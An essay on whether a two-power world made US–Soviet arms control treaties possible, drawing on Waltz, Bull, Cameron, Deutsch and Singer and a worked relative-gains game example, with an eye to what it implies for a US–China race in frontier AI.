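# Bipolarity and US–Soviet arms control: did a two-power world make the treaties possible, and what would it predict for AI?

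## What the arms treaties limited, and what "bipolar" means

Between 1972 and 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed three main agreements that capped or banned parts of their nuclear arsenals and entered into force. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first two in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement capped launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against such missiles. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and are together known as SALT I. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, abolished a class of missiles on both sides. SALT II, signed in 1979, would also have capped long-range forces, but it never entered into force because the US Senate did not ratify it.

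The two governments led hostile alliances and had good reason to distrust each other, so scholars have long asked how they reached arms agreements. One answer is that only two states had arsenals that mattered, so only two had to agree. The best-known source of this answer is Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist who argued that a world of two great powers is more stable than a world of several. The question has become practical again because many people describe frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as a race between the United States and China. If having only two powers made the 1972 agreements possible, that description is mildly encouraging. It is much less so if the agreements depended on something else, such as missile silos that a satellite could count.

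### Terms

Polarity is the number of great powers in the international system. Europe before 1914 was multipolar, the Cold War was bipolar, and the 1990s, when the United States was the only great power, were unipolar. Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons by 1964, but the Cold War still counts as bipolar because none of them came near the United States or the Soviet Union in overall power.

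Arms control is agreed restraint between rivals on weapons or their use. It does not have to reduce arsenals. The Interim Agreement, for example, let the Soviet Union finish silos it had already begun. Some arms control sets limits, meaning binding caps or bans, as the INF Treaty did. Other agreements contain only risk-reduction measures, which leave capabilities uncapped, and the standard example is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow.

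Strategic parity means rough equality in long-range nuclear forces. The historical summary in the State Department's *INF Treaty* dates Soviet parity to the mid-1970s. Mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, does not require parity. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara (1967) said the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert. He estimated that 400 of them, if delivered, would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. A country could therefore have far fewer weapons than its rival and still be able to destroy it in retaliation.

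Two weapons technologies recur throughout this history. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) shoots down incoming warheads. The Soviet Union built an ABM system around Moscow in the 1960s. A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) is one of several warheads on a single missile, each sent to its own target. The Soviet SS-20 carried three. Once missiles carry MIRVs, counting launchers no longer gives the number of warheads.

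### The Interim Agreement: a freeze on launchers

The Interim Agreement was a five-year holding action. It covered the silos and submarine tubes from which missiles fly, and put no ceiling on warheads. On land, neither side could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. At sea, each side could add tubes for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) up to a ceiling, provided it scrapped one older launcher for each new tube. The commentary and protocol in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) give these figures:

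| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers at the freeze | 1,054 | 1,618 (US estimate) |
| SLBM launchers at signature | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM ceiling, with one-for-one scrapping | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The American ICBM figure is the 1,000 Minuteman launchers in McNamara's speech plus 54 older ones, the same 54 that Washington could trade for extra submarine tubes. Because of the trading rule the totals stay put whichever way each side mixes its force: 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. (The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* prints 2,348 for the Soviet side, which does not match the sum of its parts.)

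The United States accepted fewer missile launchers partly because, according to the same entry, the agreement left out bombers and American nuclear aircraft based near Soviet territory, where the United States was ahead, and did not limit MIRVs, which it was installing. The other reason was that the Soviet missile force was growing. According to Russian Life (2007), Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, while the American total had not changed since 1967. US briefing notes from May 1972, the *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), present the freeze as a way to stop a Soviet lead from growing, since the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers.

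The agreement left several matters unresolved. The American delegation wanted to ban mobile ICBMs because they are hard to count. It gave up on the ban six days before the signing, but announced that it would regard any deployment of them as inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The two sides never agreed on a definition of a "heavy" missile. The Soviet delegation also claimed a right to more submarines if America's NATO allies Britain and France built more of their own. Washington rejected the claim, but it shows that Moscow took other countries' forces into account even in a two-party agreement.

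Each government relied on "national technical means", mostly satellites, to verify that the other was keeping its word, so neither had to admit inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide missiles.

### Why a shield can drive an arms race

The ABM Treaty rests on the idea that defending your own cities can make everybody less safe. Suppose two countries can each destroy the other in retaliation, and one of them builds a missile defence. Even if the defence is far too weak to stop a full attack, it might stop the few missiles the rival has left after being hit first. To the rival, the defence looks like part of a plan to strike first and survive. So the rival adds missiles, decoys or warheads until enough would get through again, and both countries end up where they started after spending a great deal of money.

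In late 1966 McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, put numbers on this. He compared two versions of the proposed American system, Nike-X: a lighter one with close-in defences for 25 cities, at about $9.9 billion, and a heavier one for 50 cities, at about $19.4 billion. He expected the real bills to run 50 to 100 percent higher. His estimates of American deaths in an all-out war in 1976, in millions, were:

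| | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No missile defence | 100 | 80 |
| 25 cities, no Soviet reaction | 15 | 15 |
| 50 cities, no Soviet reaction | 10 | 5 |
| 25 cities, Soviet Union adds 200 mobile missiles | 90 | 75 |
| 50 cities, Soviet Union adds 650 mobile missiles | 75 | 70 |

McNamara expected Soviet planners to study the right-hand column. A drop from 80 million American deaths to 5 million would mean that Moscow had lost its deterrent, and he thought it, in effect, "virtually certain" that Moscow would restore it. By his estimates, if Soviet leaders thought that 22 million American deaths were enough to deter, they could offset four dollars of American defence with one dollar of missiles. If they wanted 66 million, they would have to spend about $1.67 for every American dollar. Whether offence costs less than defence therefore depends on how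 much destruction a government thinks it needs to deter an attack.

The same process was already running in the other direction, with Soviet work on defences among the reasons the Pentagon was speeding up the Poseidon submarine missile and putting MIRVs on Minuteman III. At the Glassboro summit in June 1967, McNamara made this case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who was "bemused" according to the National Security Archive (2021). Three months later McNamara repeated it in a public speech, calling the process the "action-reaction phenomenon". The University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* records that in the same speech he still announced a limited American ABM system, to defend against China.

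Many strategists did not believe McNamara's theory. Michael Krepon recalls in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) that Albert Wohlstetter dismissed it as a "portentous tautology", and that Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, observed that the Soviets built up whether or not the Americans did. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank critical of the ABM Treaty, reports that the Soviet stockpile grew from about 15,000 weapons in 1972 to more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s, while the American stockpile fell from about 28,000. The treaty was in force throughout. These figures count against the simple version of McNamara's theory, since two countries reacting to each other should not move in opposite directions for a decade. They are weaker evidence against the treaty itself, because the totals include short-range weapons that SALT never covered,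 and because MIRVs were unconstrained, so each side could multiply warheads without adding a launcher. But the figures do show that a cap on defences was not enough to halt the offensive build-up.

### The ABM Treaty

The preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, calls limits on missile defence "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". The treaty allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional shield. Both sides gave up defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. New early-warning radars had to be on the country's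 edge and face outward, where they would be of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each country thus left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through.

*Nixon and Arms Control*, Garrity and Mahan's study of the White House tapes, shows that Moscow preferred a deal on defences alone, which would have left it free to continue its missile programme. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger insisted on pairing that deal with the Interim Agreement, using the planned American ABM system, Safeguard, as leverage.

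A protocol of July 1974 cut each side's two areas to one. It entered into force on 24 May 1976, according to the United Nations' *Treaty on the Limitation of Antiballistic Missile Systems* (1977). The Soviet Union kept Moscow. The United States chose its missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but shut the site down in 1976, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it judged its "supreme interests" at risk. The United States left in 2002.

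### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty required missiles to be destroyed, whereas SALT I had only frozen the number of strategic missile launchers. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, anywhere in the world, whatever warhead they carried. The superpowers classed ground-launched ballistic missiles with longer ranges as ICBMs. Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft stayed legal.

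The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 2,692 missiles destroyed, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. The United States destroyed 443 cruise missiles, 234 Pershing IIs and 169 Pershing IAs. The largest Soviet groups were 718 SS-12s and 654 SS-20s. The rules were the same for both sides, but Moscow gave up a thousand more missiles than Washington. Why it agreed is disputed, and the debate over Gorbachev's ideas and the Soviet economy needs separate treatment.

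Verification had changed greatly since 1972. Over 13 years, American teams carried out 851 inspections, and teams from the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile plants, with the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah.

Allied forces, which had complicated the SALT talks, were also an issue in the INF talks. Moscow first wanted British and French missiles to count towards a Western ceiling, but NATO insisted on a strictly bilateral deal, and the treaty followed NATO's position. West Germany also had 72 Pershing IA missiles with American-owned warheads, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl had to promise separately to scrap them.

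### Dates, 1963 to 1991

- June 1963: Washington and Moscow agree to set up the hotline.
- August 1963: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.
- July 1968: the same three sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, along with dozens of other states.
- November 1969: SALT opens in Helsinki.
- September 1971: the superpowers sign an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war.
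- May 1972: Nixon and Brezhnev sign the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement.
- July 1974: the ABM protocol cuts defended areas to one each.
- June 1979: Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II, which the US Senate never ratifies.
- November 1983: the Soviet delegation walks out of the INF talks.
- December 1987: Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty.
- July 1991: the START Treaty cuts long-range forces. It contains no limits on missile defence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* points out.
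- December 1991: the Soviet Union dissolves, and the bipolar era ends with it.

### Necessary, sufficient, helpful or irrelevant?

"Bipolarity made the treaties possible" could mean several different things, and the evidence that would refute one version leaves others standing.

The world was bipolar from the late 1940s, but the first caps on missile forces came in 1972. This suggests that having two dominant powers is not sufficient to produce limits. Because bipolarity held throughout that period, it cannot by itself explain why agreement came when it did, so something that changed in between must be part of the explanation.

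If binding arms limits required a two-power world, rivals would never agree on them when three or more great powers had to take part. A single good counterexample would disprove that general claim, but it would not quite settle the narrower claim that these treaties, on these weapons, required two-party negotiations.

If having two powers helped but wasn't necessary, agreement should be easier with fewer parties, other things being equal. Testing this requires comparing cases that differ in the number of powers but in little else, and there are few such cases in history. If the number of powers was irrelevant, three or four rivals with similar arsenals and weapons that satellites could count should have been about as able to reach agreements as two.

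We can't use SALT I alone to decide among the last three, because by 1972 there were two dominant powers, their missile forces were close enough that they could trade limits on one for limits on the other, and both could count silos by satellite.

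## The case that a two-power world made the treaties possible

If having two dominant powers made the treaties possible, or even just easier, the number of powers must matter for some reason. The best-known reasons come from Kenneth Waltz's *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964). He expanded the argument in his book *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and restated it briefly in an essay, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). Waltz mainly wanted to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union had not fought each other, not why they might sign a treaty, so using his argument to explain SALT I requires several more steps.

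### How two powers avoid war

Waltz starts from the absence of a world government to protect states from one another. Each state therefore looks after itself, and what it does for its own safety tends to alarm its neighbours. This holds for any number of great powers, but in Waltz's view the number affects how well they manage the danger.

Waltz wrote in 1964 that a world with only two great powers has no peripheries. A loss for one looks like a gain for the other, so each treats trouble anywhere as its own business. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, could speak of Czechoslovakia as a faraway country about which the British knew nothing, but Harry Truman could not say that of Korea in 1950. The result is a great many crises, which Waltz took as a sign that somebody was resisting, though most people would take them as a sign of instability. He worried more about a world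 in which one state pushes for change and the others let it.

A threat is more likely to go unanswered when there are several great powers, because each can hope that another will deal with it. An ambitious state can also hope that its opponents will not unite. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, and Hitler both gambled on this. During the Cold War, neither Washington nor Moscow doubted who its main adversary was or who would have to respond.

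The United States and the Soviet Union also relied mostly on their own strength. A great power among several needs allies, who may defect and whose value in a war is hard to judge. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz added that uncertainties about who is stronger than whom multiply as the number of powers grows. The two superpowers had allies, but neither depended on them for survival, so each could concentrate on judging one rival's strength.

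For the same reason, each superpower could overrule its allies. Waltz contrasts 1914 with 1956. When Austria-Hungary went to war in 1914, Germany had to follow, because the collapse of its main ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States refused to support them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do this because they needed American protection far more than America needed them.

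The typical mistake in a two-power rivalry is overreaction. Waltz thought this much less dangerous than miscalculation, the typical mistake in a multipolar world, because at worst it leads to unnecessary weapons and perhaps some limited wars. Preferring overreaction to miscalculation is reasonable in a theory of war, but it is awkward in a theory of arms control because it makes surplus weapons a normal product of bipolarity. Karl Deutsch and David Singer, who argued in the same year, 1964, that a larger number of powers is safer, regarded the intensity of a two-sided rivalry as a danger in itself.

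### Great powers as managers

Waltz came closer to arms control in the last chapter of the 1979 book, on the management of international affairs. He argued that a very powerful state has a large stake in how the world runs, and that few others can manage it if that state doesn't. He therefore expected great powers to take on more of the world's common tasks, including keeping the peace, when they are fewer and further ahead of other states.

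An earlier chapter of the book draws on the economics of oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. The difficulty of bargaining grows faster than the number of parties. Among *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two states have one relationship to settle, three have three, and five have ten. Enforcement also gets harder, because each party has to watch all the others.

This part of Waltz's argument bears most directly on SALT. It supports the claim that two parties can reach an agreement more easily, but it does not show that they will want one. Two firms that dominate a market are as well placed to fight a price war as to fix prices.

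### From avoiding war to signing limits

In the 1988 essay, Waltz compared his theory, which describes the pressures on governments, to a theory of markets, which describes the pressures on firms without predicting what any one firm will do. Nixon's decision to sign two agreements in May 1972 was foreign policy, and Waltz said that explaining foreign policy takes a different kind of theory, one that looks inside states.

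To get from "there are two great powers" to "they signed a binding limit", at least six things have to be true:

1. Each government knows whom it has to bargain with. Waltz supplies this, since in a bipolar world the main adversary is obvious.
2. Each government can commit its own side. This also comes from Waltz, and Suez is his evidence for it.
3. Bargaining and enforcement are cheap enough to be worth the trouble. Waltz supplies this in the 1979 book.
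4. No outsider can spoil the limit by building up while the two hold still. The gap in power that Waltz describes implies this for as long as the gap lasts.
5. Both governments expect to be better off with the limit than without it. Waltz's argument about the number of powers offers no reason for this. The economist Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control theory, supplied one, which is that limits can make a disarming first strike close to impossible. Hedley Bull and James Cameron supplied another, that limits can protect the two powers' lead over everyone else.
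6. Each side can detect cheating. In 1972 satellites made this possible, and they would have done so with any number of powers.

Waltz's explanation for why two rivals might accept limits rests on nuclear weapons. In the 1988 essay, he found it difficult to believe that bipolarity alone explained the "long peace", given how deeply the two sides distrusted each other. He thought that one of their crises might well have led to war in an earlier age, and he gave nuclear weapons much of the credit for preventing it.

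Waltz also argued that nuclear weapons reduce the need to compete in arms. A country with conventional forces always has to compare them with its rival's, because the stronger army may win. A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after being struck first has less need to compare, because even the possibility of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Beyond a certain point, more warheads add nothing to its security, so it can stop building, provided that nobody is close to being able to destroy its forces in a first strike. By 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had long been in that position, yet both were still adding weapons. Waltz called this a puzzle whose solution lay inside the two countries.

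By his own later account, then, nuclear weapons made limits possible, and domestic politics kept the two sides building anyway. Bipolarity plays the smaller role of making negotiation easier for two governments that already have a reason to negotiate.

### A shared interest in staying on top

The strongest historical case for bipolarity adds a motive, which the list lacks. On this view, Washington and Moscow were rivals who both benefited from having more influence than any other country, and they used arms control to preserve that advantage.

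Less than three months after the 1963 test ban was signed, the international relations scholar Hedley Bull saw that it favoured its sponsors. In *Bombs and Balances* (1963), he pointed out that the United States had already carried out 259 tests, the Soviet Union 126 and Britain 21. If the aim was to protect the air from fallout, it was odd that the three had waited until other countries were about to start testing in earnest. Underground tests stayed legal, but McNamara told the Senate that having to test underground would be very expensive and time-consuming for newcomers. The amendment rules also favoured the sponsors, since any change needed a majority of the parties that included all three original signatories.

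France and China refused to sign the treaty. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, wanted to begin by abolishing the missiles and aircraft that deliver nuclear weapons, in which France was weakest. China proposed a general ban on the weapons themselves. Bull thought both governments were right to see the treaty as a challenge to their nuclear ambitions, and he compared their complaint to Germany and Italy's complaint about the Versailles settlement after the First World War. He also thought the treaty's sponsors had a decent answer, which was that any international order reflects the interests of particular countries, and many countries would prefer an unfair order to none.

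James Cameron, a historian of the Cold War, has since supported this idea with archival evidence. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) starts from a problem with Schelling's explanation. If the purpose of the talks was to make a first strike impossible, the superpowers did a poor job, because both kept building more accurate missiles with more warheads through the 1970s and 1980s. Cameron argues that the two governments wanted to avoid war more broadly, by containing developments that might upset the bipolar order and draw them into a war. He quotes a later article by Bull, from 1976, which said that the treaties served a joint interest in "the existing distribution of power".

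### West Germany and the test ban

The most dangerous of these developments was the possibility of a West German bomb. Germany had been divided since 1945, no treaty had settled its borders, and West Berlin was a Western outpost deep inside East Germany. In 1958 and again in 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the Western powers leave the city. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose work Cameron draws on heavily, thinks Khrushchev was indirectly expressing a fear that West Germany would get nuclear weapons and use them to reopen the question of its borders, though many people at the time saw the demands as a test of American nerve. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, thought Moscow might treat a West German move towards its own nuclear force as a cause for war.

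By mid-1961 Kennedy was considering an obvious trade, in which Moscow would guarantee Western rights in Berlin and West Germany would renounce nuclear weapons. He held back because he did not want to force the issue on Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, who feared that renouncing the bomb would be a first step towards neutrality imposed by the superpowers.

According to Cameron, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 broke the deadlock by convincing Khrushchev that confrontation was no longer useful. The test ban then achieved informally what a formal trade would have, since a country without nuclear weapons that signed it would find it much harder to develop them. The US and Soviet governments also reached an unwritten understanding about Berlin while discussing the treaty. If Moscow left the city alone, West Germany would have less reason to want a bomb, and building one would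 risk renewed Soviet pressure on the city.

Adenauer accepted, partly because his country depended on the United States and partly because of politics at home. In return, Washington agreed to keep a large force in Germany more or less permanently. That commitment constrained West Germany further, since a national nuclear programme would have put the American presence at risk. Moscow therefore had an interest in the American guarantee to West Germany, even though it was aimed at the Soviet Union.

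This episode supports Waltz's claim that the leader of an alliance in a bipolar world can bring its allies into line, but Kennedy waited about two years and made concessions to do it. He and McNamara told Adenauer that the West would keep building up its forces, although Kennedy had come to see that American superiority could no longer protect the United States from devastating retaliation. Cameron argues that later presidents kept making such concessions to reassure their allies, mostly in the form of new weapons technology. If he is right, allies had a good deal of influence over what the treaties left out.

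### The bargain over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. The country was so poor that the CIA had described it as "near the margin of bare subsistence", so the test suggested that many others could build a bomb too. McNamara had already estimated that as many as seven countries besides West Germany might soon go nuclear, including India, Japan, Sweden and Israel. A committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, warned that if India and Egypt got the bomb, nobody could expect West Germany to go without it. Moscow told Washington, in public and in private, that it was worried too.

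The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a nonproliferation treaty until 1968 because they disagreed about how much of a nuclear role West Germany could have inside NATO. Washington had proposed a multilateral force, a fleet of missile ships with multinational crews under a council of the participating states. The plan would have given West Germany a share in nuclear operations while keeping an American veto over any launch. The Soviet government wanted Washington to disown the plan publicly before agreeing to a treaty. It also wanted the treaty to ban the existing arrangement under which the United States trained allied crews to deliver American weapons in wartime.

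In the second half of 1966 both sides gave way. Cameron attributes the timing to new evidence that India was moving towards a bomb while China continued testing. The United States abandoned its plan for the fleet without a public announcement. The Soviet Union accepted a permanent West German seat on the Nuclear Planning Group, a NATO body that discusses nuclear policy but has no weapons of its own. It also stopped asking for the explicit ban, and the treaty's first two articles were vague enough for the wartime arrangement to continue.

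The resulting treaty divided the world into five countries that could have nuclear weapons and a large majority that promised not to. The five promised only to pursue disarmament, with no dates or numbers. The weaker states still had some influence, since they got that promise and a conference to review progress, where they could regularly complain. Cameron reports that many governments in both Western and Eastern Europe nevertheless suspected the superpowers of setting themselves up to govern the rest of the world jointly.

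The two superpowers could not make every country join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, whose programme had pushed them into the compromise, refused to sign, as did Pakistan, Brazil, Israel and South Africa. France and China stayed out for decades, and West Germany did not ratify until 1975.

### Does the same motive explain SALT?

The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty fit the joint-dominance account well, because both required outsiders to give up more than the superpowers did. SALT I fits less well, since it capped the superpowers' own forces.

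Cameron connects arms control to trouble inside each bloc. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was catching up in long-range missiles, and American officials feared that West European governments would stop believing in American protection. Those governments might then make their own arrangements with Moscow or build their own bombs, as France had. Moscow had similar problems with its allies and in 1968 sent troops into Czechoslovakia. An arms deal would help Washington hold its alliance together by stopping the Soviet lead in missile numbers from growing, and it would give Moscow prestige by recognising the Soviet Union as an equal.

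This is plausible, but the evidence for a joint motive is thinner here than for 1963 or 1968. Cameron himself says that unrest at home over the Vietnam War had the most direct effect on Nixon's approach to the talks. The ABM Treaty is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the superpowers were protecting their lead over everyone else. A nationwide missile defence is most useful against a country with few missiles, so by giving it up they made sure that British, French and Chinese missiles could reach their targets, which made it easier for smaller nuclear powers to have influence.

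### What the argument predicts

Waltz's version predicts that two powers will agree more easily than several would, while the joint-dominance version also predicts when they will agree. Two hostile powers should reach agreement when an outside development threatens them both, even if they are still competing everywhere else. Germany was such a threat in 1963, as were the Chinese and Indian programmes in 1966. If the breakthroughs in SALT came instead when the two arsenals drew level, or when satellites could count missiles, the number of powers mattered less than Bull and Cameron suggest.

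The joint-dominance version also predicts that the two powers will press the rest of the world to accept treaties that bind other countries more tightly than themselves, keep control over later changes to those treaties, and help each other restrain difficult allies. It predicts that they will find it harder to limit their own weapons than to keep other countries from getting weapons.

The two versions predict different kinds of trouble when a third power rises. On Waltz's reasoning, each new party means more bargaining, and a ceiling for two becomes risky once a third state can build up to it. The original two would then be expected to refuse new limits or leave old ones, citing the third state as their reason. Bull thought the rise of France and China had pushed Washington and Moscow together. But as newcomers grow stronger, they have less reason to accept rules that others wrote, and an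 order that leaves them out stops working. His view therefore implies that cooperation between the original two will increase when a challenger appears and decline once it is too strong to exclude.

Both versions would look weaker if a two-power treaty collapsed for reasons that had nothing to do with a third country. But it is hard to say when a third power has risen. In 1963 Bull suspected that the two-power world was already passing away, and counted at least four major centres of power. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I in 1972 and the INF Treaty in 1987. A defender of the theory can reply that China was still too weak to matter, but a defender could say that after any treaty. Testing the prediction requires setting a threshold in advance, such as the point at which a third arsenal is so large that the other two powers could not safely keep to their ceiling.

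## The case that a two-power rivalry makes agreement harder

Waltz was reassured that Washington and Moscow were always watching each other, but Karl Deutsch and David Singer thought this constant attention made a two-power world dangerous. If they were right, the superpowers reached SALT I in spite of bipolarity. A later argument from game theory reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. With only two rivals, anything that helps one tends to look like a loss to the other.

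### Attention fixed on one enemy

Many scholars of the balance of power already believed that wars become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers to several. Deutsch and Singer (1964) tried to explain why in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. They considered a system stable if it avoids big wars, no country comes to dominate, most countries survive, and the system keeps its basic character.

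Like Waltz, Deutsch and Singer noted that the number of relationships grows quickly as powers are added. Waltz thought this meant more bargaining, but they saw more opportunities for countries to have something in common. A government that quarrels with a neighbour over a border may still need that neighbour as a customer, or as an ally against somebody else, so it has a reason to keep the quarrel small. The political scientist Michael Haas (1970) summarised the hypothesis as the claim that such cross-cutting alliances are most likely in multipolar systems. With only two powers, each new dispute sets the same two countries against each other.

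Their other argument assumes that a government must devote some minimum share of its foreign-policy attention to another country before the two drift towards armed conflict. If governments divide their attention evenly, each of two powers gives the other all of it, each of five gives every other power a quarter, and each of eight gives every other power a seventh. With enough powers, the share may fall below the minimum.

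Deutsch and Singer, like Waltz, were writing about war, so applying their argument to arms control means extending it. Officials who plan against a single enemy will read almost every new weapon it builds as aimed at them. Legislators will find it hard to support concessions to a country they know only as an adversary. With several powers, some of a rival's new weapons are meant for somebody else, so there is less need to match them all.

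But weapons meant for one country can also frighten another. The limited ABM system that McNamara announced in 1967 was supposed to defend against China, but it would also have stood between Soviet missiles and American cities. Deutsch and Singer also did not test their model, since Singer was still collecting the data. A footnote excludes radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons from their argument, which is a serious omission when the question is about nuclear arms. In their model, even a balance of power among several states eventually destroys itself, though a tight two-power system is much less stable. They hoped that a shift towards more powers would buy time to find a better basis for world order, provided that governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

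### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

The game-theoretic argument is about relative gains, meaning what a state gains from a deal compared with what its rival gains. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, considered situations in which doing better than a rival matters more than doing well. He found that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation between two states. This concern matters much less if the states were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and even less if there are more than two states.

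A simplified example shows why. The numbers below illustrate Snidal's point and are not his model.

Suppose two countries have agreed to limit their weapons, and each year both choose whether to keep to the limit or break it. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both break it, they have an arms race and each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each country gets a higher payoff in any single year by breaking the limit, whatever the other does, so both break it and each gets 1 instead of 3.

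The agreement can hold if the countries face the same choice every year. Suppose each threatens to abandon the limit for good after a single violation. The threat works if the countries care enough about the future, which is measured by the discount factor, δ. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 today. Keeping the limit forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth 5 now and 1 in every later year, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the limit is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more.

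Now suppose that each government also dislikes its rival's success, and subtracts *r* times the rival's payoff from its own. It cares only about its own payoff when *r* = 0, and only about the gap between the two when *r* = 1. Keeping the limit is now worth 3 − 3*r* to each government, and an arms race is worth 1 − *r*. Cheating while the other complies is still worth 5, because the victim gets nothing. The same comparison as before gives a minimum discount factor of (2 + 3*r*)/(4 + *r*).

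| *r* | Both keep the limit | Arms race | Benefit of the limit over an arms race | Extra payoff from cheating once | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |

Raising *r* makes cheating more tempting, because the cheater also benefits from its rival doing worse. It also makes the agreement less valuable, because each side counts part of the other's benefit against its own. At *r* = 1 the limit is worth no more than an arms race, since the two sides stay level either way. Returning to an arms race is then no punishment for cheating, so no government that discounts the future at all would keep to the limit.

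### Adding a third power

Suppose there are three powers instead of two. Each government still puts a total weight of 0.5 on its rivals' payoffs, but splits it evenly, with 0.25 on each. The second row of the table then applies to its dealings with either rival, and the minimum discount factor falls from 0.78 to about 0.65. With five rivals and a weight of 0.1 on each, it falls to 0.56. A government that makes a deal with one rival worries less about what that rival gets, and the two of them gain on everyone else.

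This result depends on the total weight staying the same as rivals are added. If a government worries as much about the third power as about its original rival and gives it its own weight of 0.5, the minimum for each pair is again 0.78. A government may also fear its original rival far more than the new one, and then most of the weight stays on the original rival. The example also assumes that each pair has a separate agreement. Under one treaty for all three, a government that responds to a violation by building more weapons also breaks its promise to the party that did nothing wrong. Waltz thought this kind of enforcement problem would get worse as the number of powers grew.

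The relative-gains argument and Bull and Cameron's joint-dominance argument both imply that two rivals should find it easiest to agree on rules that mainly restrict other countries, as the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Such rules strengthen both rivals relative to other countries without giving either much of an advantage over the other. Limits on the rivals' own missiles should be much harder to agree on.

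### Deals that favour one side

In the example so far, both countries gain equally from the limit. In practice one side often gains more, and the two argue over the difference. Suppose the limit is worth 4 to one country and 2 to the other. The second country still gets twice what an arms race would give it. But with *r* = 0.5, it subtracts half of its rival's 4 and values the limit at 0. It values an arms race at 0.5, so it refuses the limit, as it would at any *r* above one third. If it splits the same 0.5 weight equally between two rivals, it values the limit at 1 and the arms race at 0.75, and accepts.

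A single rivalry can therefore sink an agreement that would make both sides better off, because one would gain more than the other. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, debated how common such cases are. Grieco, who defended the realist view that fear of a rival's gains often blocks cooperation, complained that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. The worked example is open to a similar complaint because it takes *r* as given, and the two camps disagree mostly about how large *r* is in real rivalries.

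### Why *r* might be small between nuclear powers

If Waltz was right that nuclear powers have less need than conventional ones to match each other's forces, then *r*, the weight each puts on relative gains, may be small. A country loses little if a deal lets its rival build another 300 silos, as long as enough of its own force would survive a first strike to retaliate.

If *r* between two such countries is only 0.1, the minimum discount factor is 0.56, lower than the 0.65 in the example with three powers that worry more about each other's gains. Two nuclear rivals could thus sustain limits more easily than three conventional powers could, and the number of powers would matter less than what their weapons can do.

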